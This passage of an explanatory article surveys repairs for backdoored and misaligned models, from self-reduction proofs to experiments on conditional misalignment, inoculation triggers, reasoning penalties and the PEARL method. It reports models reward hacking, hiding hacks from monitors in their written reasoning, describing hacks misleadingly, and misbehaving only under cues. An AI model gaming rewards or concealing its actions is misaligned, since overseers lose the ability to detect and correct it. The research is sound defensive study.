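If both values are correct, the result is correct. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is also uniformly random, so each query has a 1% chance of returning a wrong value. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is the trigger.

For example, suppose the correct rule is to multiply by 7, and an attacker has changed one of the 100 answers, so that f(13) is 50 instead of 91. The table shows what happens when the user wants the value at 13.

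| r | f(13 + r) | f(r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71 | 80 | 91 |
| 62 | 25 | 34 | 91 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 13 | 82 | 50 | 32 |

In the first two rows, the difference is −9, which wraps around to 91. Only the last two values of r give a wrong result, so the method fails on 2 of the 100 possible draws.

The user can make failure much rarer by taking the majority of five independent draws. The majority can be wrong only if at least three draws are wrong, and the chance of that is at most

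10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008%. The attacker can choose which answers to corrupt but can't predict r.

The method extends to polynomials, as Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes. For a polynomial of degree d, the user queries d + 1 points on a random line through x. If the degree is 2 and the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number larger than 3, the formula is

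f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

With three queries, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs gives a wrong result at most 3% of the time.

### Making the attacker's choice irrelevant

Goldwasser and colleagues treat planting a backdoor as choosing, from the many models that reach the same accuracy, one that misbehaves on particular inputs. Under their definition, a repair is secure if it produces essentially the same output whichever of these models it starts from. The output must also be accurate, and the repair must take fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with clean data could always train one instead.

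The suspect model must already be accurate, which the defender can check on clean test examples. The defender also has to know that the correct labels are close to some simple type of function, and the proofs assume that inputs are uniformly random. The attacker may control the model completely, but not the correct labels.

The accuracy requirement is strict. In the researchers' opening example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector that is right 90% of the time but secretly clears the seller's clients. None of the guarantees below would cover this detector, because its 10% error rate is too high.

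### Repairing a whole model

The global guarantee covers a repair that produces an entire clean model. Each input is a list of n values, all either +1 or −1. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of the values, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority of three values is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy. If the correct labels are close to a τ-heavy function, the repair works as follows:

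1. Query the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the products with large coefficients without checking all 2^n products.
2. Ignore the model's own coefficients and estimate new ones from clean labelled examples.
3. Add up the products with their new coefficients to get the repaired model.

With yes-or-no labels, the suspect model may be wrong on up to a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs, about 0.17% for the majority function. The proof shows that the model's coefficients then differ from the correct ones by at most τ/3, or ⅙ in this example. Coefficients that should be ½ stay above ⅓ in size, and those that should be zero stay below ⅙. The algorithm therefore finds the same four products whatever the backdoor is. Everything else in the repaired model comes from clean data, so the attacker has almost no influence on it.

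Heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input variables. For some of these, researchers conjecture that learning from random examples takes far longer than this repair. But the repair can require the suspect model to be extremely accurate. With 1,024 input variables and products of up to ten values, τ can be as low as 2/1,024, and the model can then be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. Confirming that by testing alone would take over 100 million tests without a failure.

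### Repairing one answer at a time

The local guarantees cover a repair that takes less computation and produces a clean answer for one input, x*. Here the inputs are points in an n-dimensional region without dents or holes, such as a ball, and the correct labels are numbers close to the values of a linear function.

The earlier trick of adding a random r fails here. Unlike in a finite group, x* + r may fall outside the region, and its distribution depends on x*, which the attacker can choose. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick a random point x in the region and a second point x′ on the line from x* through x. They choose x′ so that it, too, is uniformly random over the region when considered alone. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate is

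[r f(x′) − r′ f(x)] / (r − r′).

This extends a straight line through the two values back to x*. The repair repeats this many times and takes the median, so a few corrupted values have little effect.

The method chooses x′ along the line with a probability density proportional to r′^(n−1), which favours points far from the centre, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, a random point in the ball has a (½)^100 chance of being within half a radius of the centre. A point chosen uniformly along a line from the centre to the surface would be that close half the time, so choosing x′ this way would overrepresent points near the centre.

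As a result, x and x′ are usually far from x* and close to each other, which magnifies errors. If r = 1 and r′ = 0.98, the estimate is 50f(x′) − 49f(x). If f(x) and f(x′) are each off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 0.099.

The table summarises the main guarantees. In it, δ is the final error allowed in a local repair, and s is a security parameter that the defender can raise to make failure less likely.

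| Correct labels | What the suspect model must achieve | Queries to the model | Clean examples | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a τ-heavy function, with yes-or-no answers | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s, for the whole model | Needed | Error rate just over four times the model's permitted rate |
| Close to a linear function | Off by more than δ/20n on at most 1% of inputs | Up to 640s per answer | None | At most δ |
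| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Off by more than roughly δ/(nd²)^d on fewer than 1/(20d) of inputs | Proportional to ds per answer | None | At most δ |

The last two guarantees hold for every input, including one the attacker chose, except with a tiny probability that shrinks as s grows. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

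Error growth is a serious limitation for polynomials. With n = 100 and d = 2, the factor (nd²)^d is 160,000, so the suspect model has to be far more precise than the answer it yields. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that substantial growth is unavoidable. For instance, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) is 1 at the centre of a ball but, in high dimensions, nearly zero almost everywhere else, so someone making random queries can hardly distinguish it from a function that is always zero.

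In the basic linear repair, an attacker can still bias the answer within the permitted error. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, the defender can estimate this bias from clean examples and subtract it. The average answer is then correct, and the error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

### Why the correct answers need structure

The proofs place no restriction on the backdoor except that the model must remain accurate. They work because the correct answers at other inputs determine the correct answer at x*. If the correct answers in the 100-number example were unrelated random numbers, knowing f(53) and f(40) would not help find the answer at 13. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for functions with no structure, querying the suspect model helps no more than collecting a similar number of clean examples, so repairing the model is no easier than learning the function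 again.

Because the repair relies on structure, it also removes genuine exceptions. If the correct answer at 13 really were 50, the method would still usually return 91. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition permits this because it requires the repaired answers to be accurate on average and free of the attacker's influence, but not correct on every input.

Randomized smoothing, a defence against small malicious changes to an input, needs less structure but gives weaker protection against backdoors. It runs the model on several copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Those copies are all close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to every input in that region with little effect on overall accuracy. Random self-reduction spreads its queries across all possible inputs, and an attacker can't corrupt the answers to a large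 share of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

### Obstacles for language models

Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models. To apply it to a chatbot, the defender would need a way to turn any question into several random questions and combine the answers. Alam and Saalmann list as an open problem whether natural language has this property, called random self-reducibility, in any meaningful way.

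The assumption about inputs is another obstacle. A uniformly random string of tokens is nearly always gibberish, so accuracy on such strings means little. Nobody knows exactly how real prompts are distributed. Many prompts also have several good answers, but the guarantees assume that labels are close to a single function.

Some of the calculations inside a neural network do have the necessary structure. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, built a program that searches for self-reductions automatically. With help from language models, it found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One was the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which many neural networks use:

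σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / [2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)].

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes similar methods for matrix multiplication as a protection against hardware faults. These methods help when a chip miscalculates. In an ordinary backdoored model, however, the chip calculates correctly with weights that the attacker has tampered with, so correcting each operation would leave the backdoor in place.

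### Related guarantees

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees the model's weights and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. The attacker chooses the original function and the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is drawn at random. The paper proves that any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. The defender can repeatedly learn from small samples of the suspect model's answers, which are unlikely to include the corrupted inputs, and predict the answer at the given input each time. The defender then compares the majority prediction with the model's answer.

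"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes very general computations. A defence for large neural networks would probably have to exploit something more specific about them. This is possible in the simple case of decision trees. When inputs are uniformly random, defending a tree takes only about as long as running it once, which is faster than learning it.

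Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a limit on attackers who can only poison training labels. Training a model to recognise a trigger is itself a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, the attacker could not install rules that were too hard for the defender to learn. However, recovering the rule this way requires examples of triggered inputs, which a developer facing an unforeseen backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko also notes that recovering a trigger rule is a different problem from removing a backdoor without identifying it.

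Repairing answers one at a time may have an advantage over publishing a single repaired model. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that for some generative tasks, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model. The result assumes several advanced cryptographic tools and concerns malicious inputs rather than backdoors, so it doesn't show how to repair a backdoored chatbot.

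Cryptography might also prevent some backdoors from entering a model. Alam and Saalmann describe schemes in which a company proves that it followed an agreed training procedure, without the customer having to repeat the training. These schemes still require too much computation for large models, and they can't stop an attacker from poisoning the training data, even when the company follows the procedure.

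## Repairs that hide the flaw or wear off

The repairs available for language models come with no mathematical guarantee, so developers have to judge them by testing. The main objection to all of them is that passing the tests may only mean that the flaw now appears under conditions the tests miss. For example, penalising reward hacks taught a model to use hacks that its monitor did not detect, and fine-tuning on clean data sometimes entrenched the backdoors in a chat model. A repair that works at first can also wear off with further training, as the protection from a KL penalty did.

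### Poisonous fish recipes

*Conditional misalignment* tested three common defences against emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In one test of mixing, researchers generated thousands of recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in those for fish or seafood and none in the others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two kinds, then asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a sea-related one.

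When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The questions still had nothing to do with code, but a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) imitated the coding examples by telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, this prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

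Random testing can easily miss a flaw like this. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 happens to look like a coding template, and the model misbehaves on 22.3% of those and on nothing else. The overall failure rate is 0.0223%, and the chance that 3,000 tests find no failure is

(1 − 0.000223)^3,000 ≈ 0.51.

The same model could misbehave several times an hour for a company whose software wraps every request in such a template.

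### How a cue survives good examples

A model can fit bad examples by learning to behave worse in general or only when a certain cue is present. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning causes some of both, and that the defences mainly undo the general change.

A two-number model shows how this could happen. Let b be a general tendency to misbehave and c the extra tendency when the cue is present, with both starting at zero. The chance of misbehaviour is σ(b) without the cue and σ(b + c) with it, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Every bad example contains the cue, so it raises b and c equally. Good examples do not contain the cue, so they lower b and leave c unchanged. The values below are invented.

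| Training | b | c | Misbehaviour without the cue (%) | Misbehaviour with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples only | 2 | 2 | 88 | 98 |
| Bad and good examples mixed | −6 | 10 | 0.2 | 98 |
| Bad examples, then good ones | −6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

When the good and bad examples are mixed, each time the good ones lower b, the bad ones raise c to compensate. When the good examples come after the bad ones, nothing raises c, so lowering b also reduces misbehaviour with the cue.

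The results for real models look similar. When the researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt but far below the 22.3% after training on mixed data.

Later training on good examples may work less well in more realistic conditions. *Conditional misalignment* cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to models that had learned to hack their rewards. Misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents.

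### When the inoculation becomes the trigger

With inoculation prompting, the instruction added to the training examples can become a cue for misbehavior. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then misbehaved under harmless system prompts too, including one that told it to be a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

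In another test, the researchers used a dataset of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time with no system prompt, but close to 100% of the time with the instruction. Some also gave that name when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation instruction left a narrower trigger, which worked only with very similar wording.

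So inoculation can make a flaw rarer in general but stronger when the trigger is present. Anthropic uses the method in training Claude, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. But they measured this without the inoculation instruction.

Their models also learned from their own answers, including written reasoning, and both the self-generated answers and the reasoning seem to help. In a smaller experiment on wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies under the exact inoculation instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned replies under instructions with similar or opposite wording. However, training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

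Adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself explains only part of this drop, because answers from the same source with the reasoning deleted also lowered the rate, to 6.3%.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Written reasoning can also reveal a flaw that nobody was looking for, since a model may write that it plans to cheat. Google accidentally lost some of this evidence in a training run because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

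Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

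unmentioned hacks: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 at the start, 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46 at the end

mentioned hacks: 100 × 0.888 ≈ 89 at the start, 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80 at the end

By this rough estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

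Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Likewise, once training rewards a model for passing a test of a repair, passing it is weaker evidence that the flaw is gone.

A KL penalty can have a similar effect even though it does not target any particular words. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added one during reinforcement learning. The model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem properly. The researchers saw more emergent misalignment without the penalty, so the penalty may have reduced misalignment while making the hacking harder to notice.

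### Measuring whether a repair lasts

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges a repair by three criteria: how much of the bad behaviour it removes at first, how much returns after more training, and how well it preserves general ability. The paper measures durability in two ways, by training the repaired model on the data that caused the flaw, as in a relearning test, and by training it on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples, as a company might when adapting a model to its own needs.

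The researchers planted two flaws. The narrow one was cheating on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. They measured the share of questions on which the model was right without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. The broad flaw was emergent misalignment, which came from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and had no single trigger.

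To repair the narrow flaw, the researchers could use 1,000 questions with misleading hints and correct answers. They had no cue to target for the broad flaw, so they used 500 general questions with safe answers.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

An ordinary repair trains a model to begin its answers well, so it gets little practice at recovering once an answer has started to go wrong. He and colleagues' method, PEARL, provides that practice. It works as follows:

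1. Before the repair, collect bad answers from the flawed model.
2. Optionally, fine-tune the model briefly on good answers as a warm-up.
3. For each prompt, let the model answer several times from the beginning. Also give it the opening of a bad answer, cut off at a random point, and let it continue several times.
4. Reward only the text that the model adds, according to how well it behaves.
5. Compare each reward with the average for the same starting point, and make the better continuations more likely.

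If r is the reward for one continuation, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation for that starting point, the update depends on

A = (r − μ) / s.

Suppose one of four continuations recovers and gets a reward of +1, while the other three keep cheating and get −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the advantage A is about 1.7 for the good continuation and −0.6 for the others. If all four behave well, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon reaches this point because the model behaves well whenever it starts from a clean prompt, but bad openings keep producing a mixture of successes and failures.

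### What lasted and what came back

The table shows that the original GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, followed a misleading hint 26.1% of the time. The version with the planted flaw did so 70.3% of the time.

| Repair | Immediately after (%) | After 6,000 harmless examples (%) | After 2,000 cheating examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
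| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

After either ordinary repair, training on harmless data with no examples of cheating nearly doubled the cheating rate. With PEARL, the rate also doubled, but from a much lower level.

The next table gives the rate of misaligned answers for the broad flaw. The first row shows a control, an ordinary model that started without the flaw and received the same insecure code. Both reinforcement learning methods included the warm-up.

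| Model | At the start (%) | After 2,000 examples of insecure code (%) | After 18,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no repair | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

PEARL did best, and it kept accuracy on unrelated questions close to the original model's. The same model both provided the rewards and judged the answers, which could have biased the results in PEARL's favor, but three other judges ranked the main methods in the same order. Much of ordinary reinforcement learning's disadvantage seems to come from the warm-up. Without the warm-up, and with as many attempts per prompt as PEARL, ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

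All the repaired models became misaligned more slowly than the control, which had never had the flaw. The repairs must therefore have made the models resist learning the behaviour, whether or not they also removed the existing flaw. A model can resist relearning and still contain the flaw, as Deeb and Roger found when better fine-tuning settings undid a method designed to prevent relearning. He et al. tried three learning rates, and PEARL remained the most durable in nearly every case.

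In one setting, the repair from ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer than the repair from PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate was about 7.5% with both methods after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 it was much lower with ordinary fine-tuning than with PEARL. He et al. attribute this to repair data that directly targeted the cue. When a developer knows exactly what triggers a flaw, showing the model the right response to that trigger may be the better repair.

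### When nobody has seen the behaviour

He and colleagues assume that someone has already observed the misbehaviour. PEARL needs a model that produces bad answers and a judge that can recognise them, so a developer can't use it on a flaw that nobody suspects.

Some of the work still applies to unknown flaws. A developer can plant flaws, apply a repair that uses no knowledge of them, and measure all three criteria. They could also train a model to recover from bad openings taken from models with many different planted flaws, in the hope that this would help with an unknown one. He and colleagues suggest pooling bad answers from several flawed models, but their experiments drew on only one at a time and do not show that recovery extends to a new kind of flaw.

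The fish-recipe objection also applies to the results for the broad flaw. He et al. measured misalignment with eight general questions and 48 held-out ones, rather than with versions of those questions that imitated the insecure-code data. Misalignment could therefore be more common under a coding prompt than PEARL's low rates suggest.

### Checks for a repair

Reducing failures under a trigger is still an improvement, even if some remain. *Conditional misalignment* argues this about its own results, and the argument is persuasive for later training on good examples. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 65% of the time when prompts resembled the coding data, so a rate of 0.41% is a great reduction. The argument is weaker for the Hitler persona, where inoculation raised the rate under its own instruction from 31% to nearly 100%. A partial repair can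 also do harm if the developer relaxes other safeguards because of a clean test.

To find flaws that depend on a cue, developers should repeat their usual tests with cues from the training data. They need not know which examples were bad. They can take the formats, subjects and system prompts of every dataset they used and add them to general questions. If they used inoculation, they should also test the instruction, its opposite and some loose rewordings. To be 95% likely to see at least one failure at a rate of 0.41%, they would need about

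ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730

independent answers for each cue, or 36,500 for 50 cues. That is affordable, but it won't find an attacker's arbitrary trigger unless the trigger is among the cues they try.

Developers should then train a copy of the repaired model on harmless data and repeat the tests, including those with cues. This matters most when customers will fine-tune the model. Passing is only modest evidence that the repair will last, because this training doesn't bring back every flaw. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless data brought back some of the cheating but not the emergent misalignment.

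A relearning test is more demanding, but it requires data that teaches the flaw, so for an unforeseen failure mode, developers can only run it on planted flaws. They should try several learning rates and amounts of data, and give the same training to a control model that never had the flaw. If the repaired model learns the behaviour faster than the control, the repair probably left part of the flaw in place. If it learns more slowly, the repair has made the behaviour harder to teach, but the flaw may still appear under a cue the test did not include.
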